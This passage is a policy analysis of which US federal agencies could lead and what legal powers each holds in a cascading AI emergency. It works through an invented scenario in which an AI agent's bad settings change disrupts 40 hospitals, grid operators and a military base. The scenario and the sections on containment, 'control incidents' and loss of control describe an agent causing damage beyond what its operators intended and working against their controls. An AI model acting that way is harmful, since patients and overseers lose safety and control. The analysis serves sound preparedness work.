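The last set of rules covers the government's relations with the companies that run essential services. President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22) on April 30, 2024, replacing an Obama-era policy. The memorandum made CISA the national coordinator for the security and resilience of critical infrastructure, according to SecurityWeek's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum for Critical Infrastructure*. It also kept the list of 16 sectors, each with one or two sector risk management agencies.

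| Sector risk management agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
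| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Health and Human Services with Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |

A sector agency helps companies in its sector prepare for emergencies, shares information with them and supports them when something goes wrong. Because Congress wrote these basic duties into law in 2021, they would remain in force even if President Trump withdrew NSM-22. The duties don't put the agency in charge of a national response, but they give it contacts that any leader would want.

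AI is not one of the government's critical infrastructure sectors. A company that develops AI models would most naturally fall under the information technology sector, which the Department of Homeland Security oversees. The hospitals, banks and power companies that use those models fall under three other departments. Homeland Security would therefore know the developer, the other departments would know its customers, and none would have a duty to follow one AI model across all the sectors that depend on it. CISA's role as national coordinator is the closest to such a duty.

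The sector agencies had also made little progress in assessing the danger by the end of 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined 17 assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure. Most did not fully identify the risks, and none rated them by both potential harm and likelihood. The agencies noted that they had been given only 90 days, and GAO attributed much of the problem to incomplete guidance from the Department of Homeland Security. The department agreed to improve the guidance and, as of February 2026, expected to finish by March 31, 2027.

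### What the administration's review has changed

The delay partly results from a wider review of emergency policy. In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which aims to give state and local governments a larger part in preparing for disasters. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) presents the order as a way to reduce complexity in federal policy. The Department of Homeland Security told GAO that the review had paused implementation of NSM-22. The department did not expect final guidance before June 2026, and agencies would then need more time to act on it.

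In December 2025, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the administration planned to re-examine its basic policies on cyber operations and on responding to major attacks. PYMNTS's summary of that report listed PPD-41 and NSM-22 among those policies. The administration published its cyber strategy in March 2026 without the action plan that was supposed to accompany it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy*.

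The White House's *2026 National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, is the clearest sign of a change in thinking. It declares that the all-hazards approach, which uses the same basic arrangements for every emergency whatever its cause, "has reached the limit of its utility". The National Response Framework is based on that approach. The strategy calls for investment to follow specific risks. In principle that could lead to a plan for AI emergencies, but a general statement about priorities does not change who coordinates one.

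The administration has finished one replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). In June it set new rules for national security systems, the computer systems that the government uses for military, intelligence and classified work. These systems have their own channels for reporting incidents, and the director of the National Security Agency issues their emergency directives. The memorandum separates them further from the civilian arrangements under CISA.

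No public order appears to have replaced HSPD-5, PPD-41 or PPD-44 by early December 2026, and the Congressional Research Service treated HSPD-5, PPD-44 and the National Response Framework as current in June. NSM-22 also appears to remain in effect, though agencies have stopped carrying it out. FEMA may change too, since Trump has suggested dissolving it in its current form and a review council delivered its recommendations in May. Officials would have to rely on the existing rules in an emergency this winter, although the administration has been preparing to revise them for almost two years.

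### Applying the rules to the 40 hospitals

In the invented scenario, an AI agent that maintains building software makes the same bad change at 40 hospitals, two grid operators and a military base. At hour 6, staff at the hospitals, one grid operator and the base are each dealing with their own symptoms, and none of the rules yet determines who leads. The third condition in HSPD-5 requires several agencies to be responding to "the incident", but nobody yet knows that these problems are a single incident. PPD-41 could cover a group of related incidents, but nobody has noticed a connection. The National Response Framework is always in effect, but nobody has a reason yet to propose a lead agency under it.

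By hour 24, several officials have a claim to lead. A storm has cut the power, and because health and energy officials are both heavily involved, HSPD-5 points to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The thinking behind PPD-44 points to the agency with the most authority over the problem, but health officials could reasonably say that this is a hospital emergency, and energy officials could say that the hospitals would be fine if the power came back. One way to reconcile the two directives is to let one of those departments lead while the Secretary of Homeland Security coordinates support from the rest. Two cabinet members would still have a claim to decide, say, whether a spare generator should go to a hospital or to the grid operator's control room.

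The storm could again change who leads. It gives a governor an ordinary reason to ask for a Stafford declaration, and if the President declares an emergency, FEMA takes over coordination. PPD-44 would then no longer apply, because it doesn't cover Stafford Act operations. A health official who had led for half a day might have to hand over to FEMA because of a thunderstorm that was only part of the cause. A major disaster declaration would be harder to justify. The definition includes storms, but this one only brought down a power line, and the agent's settings caused most of the damage.

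The software company finds the agent's changes in its logs at about the same time, which triggers PPD-41. The incident would probably rate at least a 3 on the severity scale because of the danger to patients. The FBI would lead threat response and CISA would lead asset response. The two efforts could soon conflict, because investigators would want the altered systems left alone until they had copied the evidence, while engineers would want to restore the old settings immediately. PPD-41 directs responders to balance the needs of an investigation against public safety and a quick recovery, but it doesn't specify who decides how to balance them.

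Neither agency would coordinate the whole response. The Secretary of Defense would manage the incident on the base's part of the military network, and the Department of Veterans Affairs would decide when to restart its own hospitals' systems. If the Secretary of Homeland Security declared a significant incident under the 2021 law, CISA would have a stronger position with the private hospitals and the grid operators, but the declaration would not cover the base's national security systems.

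Under these rules, no one is clearly responsible for deciding whether the developer should suspend the agent. The FBI could describe suspension as a way to reduce an immediate threat, and CISA could describe it as a way to protect other customers. PPD-41 tasks both agencies with identifying other victims, so both might ask the developer for the same customer list. The directive gives neither agency any new power to make the developer act.

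If the departments can't agree, only the President can settle the dispute with an order. Disputes about a cyber incident go first to the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee of senior officials from the main agencies. The annex to PPD-41 names the President's cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, as the group's chair, but the first Trump administration abolished the coordinator's post in 2018. A dispute can then go from the group to the National Security Council's committees of deputies and cabinet members. The President's homeland security adviser can press the departments to compromise, but these directives give the adviser no power over them, and HSPD-5 expressly grants presidential assistants no authority to give orders to agencies. Until the President decides, each department may lawfully continue with its own plan.

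## What health, energy, cyber and defence agencies can each order

While the President is deciding, each department can carry out only the parts of its plan that Congress has authorized. The departments' powers vary widely. The Secretary of Energy can order a private company to keep a power plant running, but the Secretary of Health and Human Services has no similar power to make a private hospital move its patients. The powers also differ in what triggers them and how long they last, because Congress wrote most of them for a particular emergency, such as an epidemic or an attack on the grid.

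### Health

Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act lets the health secretary declare a public health emergency. The secretary must find either that a disease or disorder presents such an emergency or that one "otherwise exists". The statute lists serious outbreaks and bioterrorism as examples, but neither is required. American Action Forum's *Public Health Emergencies in the United States* notes that the most common declarations cover a single state after severe weather. A loss of cooling in hospitals in July would probably qualify, whatever the cause.

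A declaration lasts 90 days unless the secretary ends it sooner or renews it. The secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours and keep the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Justice and the FBI informed, according to *A Public Health Emergency Declaration*, a guide from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness arm.

The declaration mostly releases money and relaxes rules. The secretary can make grants, sign contracts, fund investigations, extend reporting deadlines and hire up to 500 people directly in a year. The secretary gains further powers if the President also declares an emergency, as ASPR's *Legal Authority of the Secretary* explains. For example, the Social Security Act then lets the secretary waive penalties for hospitals that transfer emergency patients before stabilising them. That would help a hospital with an overheated operating theatre, but the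 hospital would still decide whether to use the waiver.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services comes closest to command over federal medical teams. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 put the secretary in charge of the federal public health and medical response. It also called for an agreement that would let the secretary take operational control of other departments' emergency medical assets, though members of the armed forces stay under the Secretary of Defense. Neither provision lets the secretary give orders to the staff of a private hospital.

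### Energy

The Secretary of Energy can give much stronger orders. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, deals mainly with attacks on the grid. Under the department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a "grid security emergency" begins once the President gives the secretary a written finding that one exists. The secretary may then, without notice or a hearing, order whatever measures seem necessary to protect or restore the high-voltage grid. Owners, users and operators of critical electric infrastructure must obey. Under the U.S. Code, an order expires within 15 days, and each renewal requires a new written finding from the President.

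The definition of a grid security emergency fits AI emergencies poorly. It covers physical attacks, electromagnetic pulses, solar storms and any "malicious act using electronic communication", if they seriously harm the grid's reliability or are about to. It could cover a hacker using an AI agent to blank the screens in a control room, but probably not an agent blanking them by mistake, because nobody would have acted with malice. Loss of control is the hardest case, because lawyers could argue for days about whether a program that works against its operators is committing a malicious act. Congress included solar storms, so it clearly didn't think a culprit was always essential, but it left out accidents.

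Section 202(c) of the same act does not require a culprit or a presidential finding. The U.S. Code lets the secretary use it in wartime, or in an emergency resulting from a surge in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, "or other causes". The secretary can order private companies, municipal utilities and cooperatives to connect their systems, or to generate, deliver or transmit electricity. An order lasts for the time it specifies, but one that conflicts with environmental law expires after 90 days unless the secretary renews it.

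The Congressional Research Service once described the Department of Energy's emergency power as broad enough to require almost any temporary change to the electricity system. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since narrowed that power in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), a case about an order that kept an old Michigan coal plant open after state regulators had approved its closure. The court held that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply that requires immediate action by the department itself rather than the states. It vacated the order, according to Howland's *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (2026).

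A blackout is much closer to what the judges had in mind than a planned closure was. They accepted that the department had used the power properly in short crises, such as blackouts after extreme weather. But the department would now be wise to explain why the state and its utilities can't handle a blackout themselves, which could be hard to show on the first day of a local one.

In August 2026 President Trump also gave the secretary a power over equipment. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) lets the secretary make owners isolate, disconnect or remove some foreign-made equipment in substations, control rooms and power stations. This includes backup generators, and the secretary may take related software into account. Before ordering a disconnection, the secretary must consult four other senior officials and consider the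 effect on essential services. This power over private machinery is unusually direct, but it applies only to equipment with links to certain foreign governments or other foreign entities of concern, so it would not cover a faulty American AI agent.

### Cyber

The Secretary of Homeland Security holds the legal power behind CISA's directives to civilian federal agencies. Binding operational directives usually set standing rules. CISA (2026) issued one in June requiring agencies to fix the most dangerous software flaws first. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four of the directive's criteria.

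Emergency directives are for a substantial threat that officials know about or reasonably suspect. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary can direct an agency head "to take any lawful action" in operating a threatened system, which seems to include disconnecting it. The secretary must use the least intrusive means possible and keep the order in force for the shortest practicable time. CISA can set tight deadlines. As of Tuesday, October 27, 2026, it was giving agencies until that Thursday to address flaws in PHP, software that runs many websites, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (2026).

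This law doesn't neatly fit an AI agent that has its customer's permission to change settings. Part of the U.S. Code's definition of an "incident" covers events that endanger a system "without lawful authority", and the agent arguably has that authority. CISA could instead treat the agent as a threat or a vulnerability, so the wording probably wouldn't delay CISA for long.

A more serious limit is that the directives bind agencies, not private companies. They can cover a system that a contractor runs for an agency, but the agency then has to make the contractor act. According to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the June directive does not apply to contractors, although agencies must review their contracts. The government can at least reach its suppliers quickly. After CISA issued an emergency directive about Cisco networking equipment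 in February, FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, emailed every provider in its marketplace to say that this was "NOT a test". *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (FedRAMP, 2026) reproduces the email.

CISA has no similar chain of contracts reaching most private hospitals. CSIS points out that private companies don't have to cooperate with the government except under some regulations, contracts and national emergency powers. CISA can use a narrow subpoena power to make an internet provider identify the owner of a vulnerable device. It can then warn the owner, but it can't make them fix the device.

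CISA's directives also exclude military, intelligence and other national security systems. In November 2026, a reporter asked CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, about an outage of the National Security Agency's (NSA's) internal communications system. He referred the question to the Defense Department, according to Starks's *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (2026).

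If a judge finds probable cause that a search will turn up evidence of a crime, FBI agents can search a company's servers and copy or seize what the warrant covers, normally within 14 days. For some hacking crimes, one judge can authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. The FBI can also make communications and cloud providers preserve records for 90 days, renewable once, while it seeks a court order.

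These powers depend on a suspected crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, so an honest mistake by a software company or its AI agent may not violate it. A search warrant also doesn't let the FBI order a company to restore its service.

### Defence and finance

The Department of Defense can lend generators, engineers, doctors and aircraft, but it has almost no power to give orders to civilians. It normally helps after another authority asks and the Secretary of Defense approves. Under the Stafford Act, a governor can ask the President to send military help before any disaster declaration. Those forces can spend up to ten days clearing debris and restoring essential public services.

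Local commanders can act faster under "immediate response authority", which comes from the department's own policy. A commander may help if a civil authority asks, lives or valuable property are in danger, and there is no time to get approval from above. The commander must report the decision immediately and review the need for help within 72 hours. A base could send a generator to a nearby hospital the same morning. Commanders may not use this authority to compel civilians.

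The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Soldiers may deliver a generator to a hospital, but they generally may not search a software company or seize its servers. The best-known exception is the Insurrection Act, which covers rebellion and serious obstruction of the law and is poorly suited to handling a software fault. The 1878 law doesn't apply to National Guard troops under a governor's command.

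Cyber Command directs military operations in cyberspace. Its commander also heads the NSA, according to Horizon, and therefore issues the emergency directives for national security systems. Neither post includes a general power to give orders to a hospital or grid operator, so some of the government's best technical experts could help those organisations only if invited.

The Treasury's powers are mainly financial. It can freeze the property of people and groups under US sanctions, including some hackers. If the President proclaims a banking emergency, a 1933 law lets the Treasury secretary restrict the business of banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System. In a cyber incident, a Treasury office shares warnings with financial companies and coordinates the response, but this role gives it no authority over other sectors.

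### The main powers compared

| Agency | Power | Trigger | Who must obey | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | Public health emergency declaration | Health secretary finds an emergency | No private hospital; the declaration mainly releases money and relaxes rules | 90 days, renewable |
| Energy | Grid security emergency order (section 215A) | President's written finding of an attack, electromagnetic pulse or solar storm | Owners, users and operators of critical electric infrastructure | 15 days; each renewal needs a new presidential finding |
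| Energy | Emergency electricity order (section 202(c)) | War, or a supply emergency that needs immediate federal action | Companies and public bodies that generate, transmit or distribute electricity | Set in the order; 90 days, renewable, if it conflicts with environmental law |
| Homeland Security, through CISA | Emergency directive | Known or reasonably suspected substantial threat to an agency's information security | Civilian federal agencies | Set in the directive; as short as practicable |
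| Homeland Security, through CISA | Binding operational directive | Known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk | Civilian federal agencies | No fixed limit |
| Justice, through the FBI | Search warrant | Judge finds probable cause | Whoever holds the property or data | Normally 14 days to carry out the search |
| Justice, through the FBI | Order to preserve records | FBI request while it seeks a court order | Communications and cloud providers | 90 days, renewable once |
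| Defense | Immediate response authority | Urgent request from a civil authority | Military personnel only | Review within 72 hours |
| Defense, through the NSA director | Emergency directive for national security systems | Threat to those systems | Agencies that run them | Set case by case |
| Treasury | Limits on banking business | President proclaims a banking emergency | Federal Reserve member banks | Until the emergency period ends |

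### Conflicts in the 40-hospital scenario

By hour 24 of the invented scenario, a storm has cut the power and the software company has found the AI agent's changes. The health secretary could declare a public health emergency at once, and the energy secretary could probably order neighbouring utilities to send electricity if the state needed federal help to get it. The grid security power would be harder to use because the President would have to find in writing that a malicious act had occurred or was imminent, and investigators haven't ruled out either sabotage or a mistake. If the President made that finding and the cause proved to be a mistake, the United States would have wrongly announced an attack.

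The first conflict is over whether to disconnect the building-management software that all 43 sites share. CISA could issue an emergency directive telling the Department of Veterans Affairs to take the software offline at its hospitals, in case the agent is still changing settings. Health officials might want to keep it online, because engineers can use it to correct the cooling at many hospitals remotely. The directive would not bind private hospitals, so a private hospital could keep the software online while a VA hospital with the same fault disconnected it.

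The legal duty to use the least intrusive means should push CISA towards cutting off only the agent and leaving the building software running. That would be a sensible compromise if engineers could separate the two within an hour or so. If they couldn't, CISA would have to weigh the danger of further changes against the danger of losing remote control of the cooling, and it knows far more about the first than the second. The law requires CISA to notify the head of the affected agency when it issues the directive, but not to consult a doctor first.

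Security work can also cause an outage, even when everyone agrees it is necessary. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton linked the NSA's November outage to work on fixing PHP, according to DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026). An agency can go a few days without a messaging system, but a hospital that loses cooling may have to move patients within hours.

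The second conflict, between restoring power and preserving evidence, is especially difficult at the grid operator because restarting the control-room computers erases any evidence in their memory. If officials suspected sabotage, a judge could issue a warrant for the computers while the Energy secretary, acting on a presidential finding, ordered the company to restore the grid immediately. Section 215A protects a company that breaks electricity or environmental rules to obey the secretary, but it doesn't similarly protect one that ignores a search warrant.

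This conflict is worst when officials suspect an attack, because suspicion of malice strengthens the powers of both departments. In an ordinary malfunction, the FBI might have no grounds for a warrant and the engineers could carry on with the repair, but at hour 24 nobody knows whether the cause is a malfunction or an attack.

Agencies can reduce the conflict by deciding the order of work beforehand. CISA's February directive on Cisco equipment told agencies to collect forensic evidence as well as install security updates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws*. With 43 affected sites, investigators could perhaps take full copies from two or three and let the others restart immediately. A hospital with patients at risk should be among those that restart.

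A third conflict could arise over scarce electricity. Section 215A also covers power lines that serve critical defence facilities, so the Energy secretary could order a utility to supply the base before its other customers. The health secretary might want the same electricity for hospitals whose generators had failed, but has no authority over the utility. The Energy secretary would therefore make a partly medical decision, even if the health department was leading the federal response. The base's commander could ease the shortage by lending a generator, if the base could spare one.

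### Why powers don't transfer to the lead agency

Congress usually gives a power to a named official for a stated purpose, and naming a lead agency changes neither the official nor the purpose. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency has no power to act until Congress confers it. If the health department were leading, it could ask the Energy secretary to order electricity sent to the hospitals, but it could not issue the order itself. The order would also have to meet the conditions of the Federal Power Act, and a court reviewing it would look for evidence about electricity supply rather than hospital beds. The Michigan case was a reminder that even the department that holds a power can lose in court if it goes beyond what the law allows.

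One agency can pay another for services or borrow its staff, but neither arrangement gives it the other agency's legal authority. A CISA engineer on loan to the health department, for example, can give advice there but can't use the Secretary of Homeland Security's power to issue directives.

The President has more freedom with powers that Congress gave to the President personally. Section 301 of title 3 of the U.S. Code lets the President delegate them to the head of a department or agency, or to another of its officials whose post requires Senate confirmation. The delegation must be in writing and published in the Federal Register, and the President remains responsible for what the official does. In the August order on the grid, Trump authorised the Energy secretary in this way to use the President's emergency economic powers.

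A national security adviser who holds no other office could not receive a power under section 301, because the post doesn't require Senate confirmation. This limit would have made little difference in June 2026, when, according to Horizon, Marco Rubio was doing that job while serving as Secretary of State. The President also can't delegate powers the President doesn't have, such as issuing a search warrant, which is a judge's job.

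Section 301 also doesn't let the President move a power that Congress gave to one secretary to another official. The President can tell the Energy secretary to issue an order, and can dismiss a secretary who refuses, but can't use section 301 to give the secretary's power to the director of CISA. Lawyers disagree about how far a President can dictate a decision that Congress assigned to a secretary, but the law on CISA's directives says that the Secretary of Homeland Security acts "subject to direction by the President". Congress can also require an official to decide in person. For example, when a threat is imminent, the Secretary of Homeland Security may authorise certain defensive tools on agency networks without waiting for an agency to comply with a directive, but may not delegate that decision.

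It is unclear whether the President can delegate the written finding that declares a grid security emergency. Section 215A doesn't expressly forbid it, so a President could perhaps assign the finding in advance to a cabinet member who would be easier to reach at night. If that were the Energy secretary, the same official would declare the emergency and issue the orders, without the President as a check on either.

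## The case for using existing emergency plans

One argument for using existing emergency plans is that a hospital without power needs the same help whatever caused the outage. Most of the work in a cascading AI emergency would be consequence management, which health officials, utilities and FEMA already do after every big storm. They know the current plans and one another, and under pressure they would probably do what they had practised even if a newer plan required something else.

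The strongest argument for using existing plans is timing. A special plan for AI emergencies can begin only after someone realises that an AI system is involved. In the invented 40-hospital scenario, the software company doesn't find the AI agent's changes until about hour 24, when health and energy officials have been working under their ordinary plans for most of a day. Switching to an AI plan would give them new leaders and reporting lines while ambulances were moving patients, and they might have to switch back if the cause turned out to be something else.

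Several organisations hold at least part of this view. *AI in the Cyber Trenches*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, supports adding AI scenarios to existing response playbooks (written instructions for handling an incident) because "even the most reliable systems can fail". R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* also favours building on current cybersecurity practice. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, similarly advises that companies with established plans "should update their playbooks to handle AI incidents". Errol Weiss, security chief of the healthcare sector's information-sharing centre, told Cybersecurity Dive that bypassing existing groups "would risk confusion for operators". All of this advice concerns playbooks and information-sharing, which are easier to agree on than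 the question of which department should lead.

### The policy built on this view

The White House took much the same approach in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July. The plan calls for adding AI to "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices" in government and industry, so that a failed AI system does as little damage as possible to critical services. It gives the work to several agencies:

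- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes voluntary technical standards, should work with industry to include AI in the standards and tools of incident response teams. The tools include "fly-away kits", portable equipment that a team takes to the site.
- CISA's playbooks for cyber incidents and software flaws should cover AI. They should also require agencies' information security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers, their privacy officials and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models with their developers.
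- The Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence should encourage people to share information about AI vulnerabilities.
- The Department of Homeland Security should set up a centre for sharing AI threat information across all the critical infrastructure sectors.

These steps would give a leader better advice, but none of them determines who leads. The White House has also become less committed to the all-hazards approach behind them, as its June 2026 resilience strategy showed.

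NIST first asked whether the existing guidance was sufficient. Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories of AI incident in *AI Incident Management* (2026), presented at a workshop on May 14, 2026. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone attacks an AI system, for example by stealing the model or corrupting its training data. In an AI-induced incident, the misuse or malfunction of an AI system harms others. NIST and CAISI planned to update existing cybersecurity practices to cover attacks on AI and to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction, concentrating on national security and public safety.

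Critics of the existing plans are partly right, since a second set of recommendations is needed. NIST's main incident response guide, SP 800-61, has a long history and was revised in 2025, but *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes it as guidance for cybersecurity incidents. The agent in the 40-hospital scenario malfunctions without anyone attacking it, so it is the kind of incident for which NIST has less to build on.

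NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) is a November bulletin about a workshop in which more than 400 people took part ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current term for advanced AI). Its list of future work includes updating SP 800-61 and clarifying responsibilities among the companies that develop, deploy and use models. This work would help the hospitals in the scenario, whose engineers would otherwise have to guess whether to call the software company or the agent's developer. It would not divide responsibilities among federal departments, which NIST has no authority to do.

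The Department of Homeland Security had tried to set out AI roles before the Action Plan, in its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, issued in November 2024. The framework recommends voluntary practices for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments. CISA officials told GAO that it deals with how much harm AI could do but not how likely the harm is. The framework mostly covers safe design and use of AI, so it would help more with preventing an emergency than with managing one. The department doesn't appear to have updated or formally withdrawn it under the current administration, so its standing is uncertain.

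### A rule for choosing the leader

Keeping the existing plans still requires a way to choose which department leads. One rule that fits this approach is that the agency responsible for handling the largest current harm leads, then hands over in writing when a harm that another agency handles becomes larger. The Department of Health and Human Services would lead if the greatest danger were to patients, and the Department of Energy would lead if a blackout were doing the most damage. HSPD-5 and PPD-44, the main presidential directives on coordination, don't contain this rule. It is close to PPD-44's preference for the agency with the most authority over the problem, but officials can apply this rule to an AI emergency without knowing the cause.

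"Largest" would need a definition, or departments would be comparing deaths with dollars. Officials could rank immediate danger to life first, then the number of people without an essential service, then economic loss. They would also have to classify harm by who suffers it. Danger to a patient whose ventilator has no electricity would count as a health harm, even though the remedy is to supply electricity.

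The leader shouldn't change with every new report. Officials could transfer the lead only if they expect the new harm to remain the largest for at least 12 hours. A one-page handover note could list the current priorities, unfilled requests, unresolved disputes and the exact time of the transfer. Somebody also has to compare the harms. The Secretary of Homeland Security is the obvious choice under HSPD-5, but would hardly be neutral if CISA or FEMA were a candidate to lead.

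### Applying the rule to the 40 hospitals

At hour 6 of the scenario, operating theatres at eleven hospitals are too warm, so under the rule the health department would lead. It wouldn't need to know about the AI agent or the trouble at the military base. This clearly improves on the present directives, which give nobody a firm claim to lead at that hour. But the rule works only if someone reports the harm. If each hospital treats its cooling problem as a local repair, federal health officials won't know they need to lead.

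After the storm cuts the power, the rule favours the health department because patients face the greatest danger. This holds even though energy officials could argue that restoring electricity would help patients more than anything the health department can do. Health officials would decide which hospitals most need power and ask the Energy secretary to help those first, though the secretary could refuse.

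A presidential emergency declaration under the Stafford Act would override the rule and put FEMA in charge of coordination. The handover note would be most useful then, because FEMA would immediately need to know which hospitals were still waiting for generators. Without a declaration, the health department would probably still lead at hour 72, when power is back but hospitals are full and postponing operations. One department would then have led for almost the whole emergency, which is more stability than the rule's critics might expect.

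The rule doesn't account for harm that hasn't happened yet. From hour 24, the most urgent question is whether the agent is still changing settings for other customers. Those customers have reported nothing, so they don't count towards the largest current harm. Even if the health department moved patients effectively, the agent could be switching off cooling in more hospitals.

Officials could also count expected harm, which would help them set priorities but would be a poor way to choose a leader. Suppose they thought there was a 10 percent chance that the agent would make the same change at 400 more hospitals. The expected number of additional hospitals would be 0.1 × 400 = 40, as many as the agent had already affected, which is a strong reason to put containment near the top of the list. But nobody at hour 24 has a sound basis for the 10 percent, and a department that wanted the lead could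 argue for a higher figure.

A simpler option would be to keep the health department in the lead and make CISA responsible for pursuing containment as soon as anyone suspects a software fault. CISA already leads asset response in significant cyber incidents, so this would require a change to the plans but no new organisation. It would work as long as the two agencies agreed, but a dispute over disconnecting the building software would still have to go to the White House.

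### Whether the plans can handle containment

Existing plans work best for hazards that responders recognise and that end on their own, as storms do. An AI agent may keep causing damage until someone stops it. *AI Incident Response* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that traditional playbooks fail for autonomous AI. Andrea Brennen of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, gave a practical reason at the NIST workshop: finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks (*AI Incident Response Guidebook*, 2026). Brennen therefore recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, describing what to do with the system during those weeks.

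Plans designed around intruders may also not cover most AI failures. In-Q-Tel and a partner analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95 percent were unintentional. News reports are not a random sample, and the incidents predate today's AI agents, so the true share could be quite different now. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that an AI emergency will begin with an attacker.

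Agencies can add containment to existing guidance, and they have begun to do so. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices that draw explicitly on NIST's cybersecurity guidance. Under these practices, companies should monitor their agents for unexpected activity, keep evidence, shut down undesired activity, check that containment works before letting an agent resume, and notify the government. The three agencies published the practices in October, about three months after the most serious incidents of that summer, without needing a new emergency body.

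The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they "may also apply to deployers". They define a control incident as one in which an agent's significant uninstructed actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that its operator imposed. The agent in the scenario had permission to change the settings and was trying to correct errors. Its developer could reasonably decide that this was an ordinary malfunction rather than a control incident, and the practices would then be of little use to the hospitals.

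Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". One of the ten practices calls for companies to coordinate with affected parties, but it is voluntary, so a hospital can't insist on it and may not know which company to call. The October document is decent evidence that agencies can adapt existing guidance quickly, but it leaves the decision to stop an AI agent with the company that runs it.

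### How well the agencies understand AI in their own sectors

The existing plans assign much of the work to sector risk management agencies because they are supposed to know their sectors best. GAO's 2024 audit is the main test of whether they do for AI. GAO drew six basic activities from federal guidance on risk assessment and checked them with outside experts and the Department of Homeland Security. It graded all 17 assessments that nine agencies had submitted against them, covering the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and one subsector. GAO counted an activity as fully addressed only if the assessment included every element of it.

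| Activity | Assessments that fully addressed it | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identifying uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identifying potential risks | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluating the level of risk | 0 | 17 partly or not at all |
| Identifying ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Matching those ways to specific risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

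The agencies knew where their sectors used AI and could list protective measures. One assessment included "kill-switch mechanisms" for compromised AI systems. But only one assessment estimated how likely the risks were, so most agencies had no sound basis for deciding which AI failures to prepare for first. GAO withheld the sectors' names, so outsiders can't tell how health and energy compared with the others.

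GAO's only recommendation was that the Department of Homeland Security quickly complete its guidance and share it with every sector agency. The department first expected to finish by March 31, 2025, but in February 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open, and the expected date had moved to March 31, 2027. Meanwhile, President Trump had rescinded the order that required the agencies to assess AI risks every year.

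Defenders of the existing plans can fairly answer that any new AI office would start with the same gaps. CISA officials told GAO that there was little historical data for estimating how likely the risks were, and reorganising the government wouldn't produce more. The assessments also date from January 2024, when AI agents were much less capable, and the 90-day deadline was tight. These reasons excuse a weak first attempt better than they excuse the two-year delay in the guidance meant to improve the next assessments.

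### CISA's lost staff and its plans to rebuild

The existing plans also rely heavily on CISA. The agency has lost almost 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, since President Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). Its acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire 300 people, which would replace less than a third of those who left. In August 2026, a group of House Democrats asked GAO to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's ability to do its job.

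CISA published a ten-page strategy, *CISA 2030*, on October 26. *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026) reports that it largely reaffirms the agency's existing roles. CISA plans to begin reviewing its core services within 60 days, act on the results over the following 180 days, and report on progress after a year. According to *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (Pogorelec, 2026), the agency also promises to modernise planning and exercises, better equip advisers in ten regional offices, and lead national work on securing new technologies, including superintelligence.

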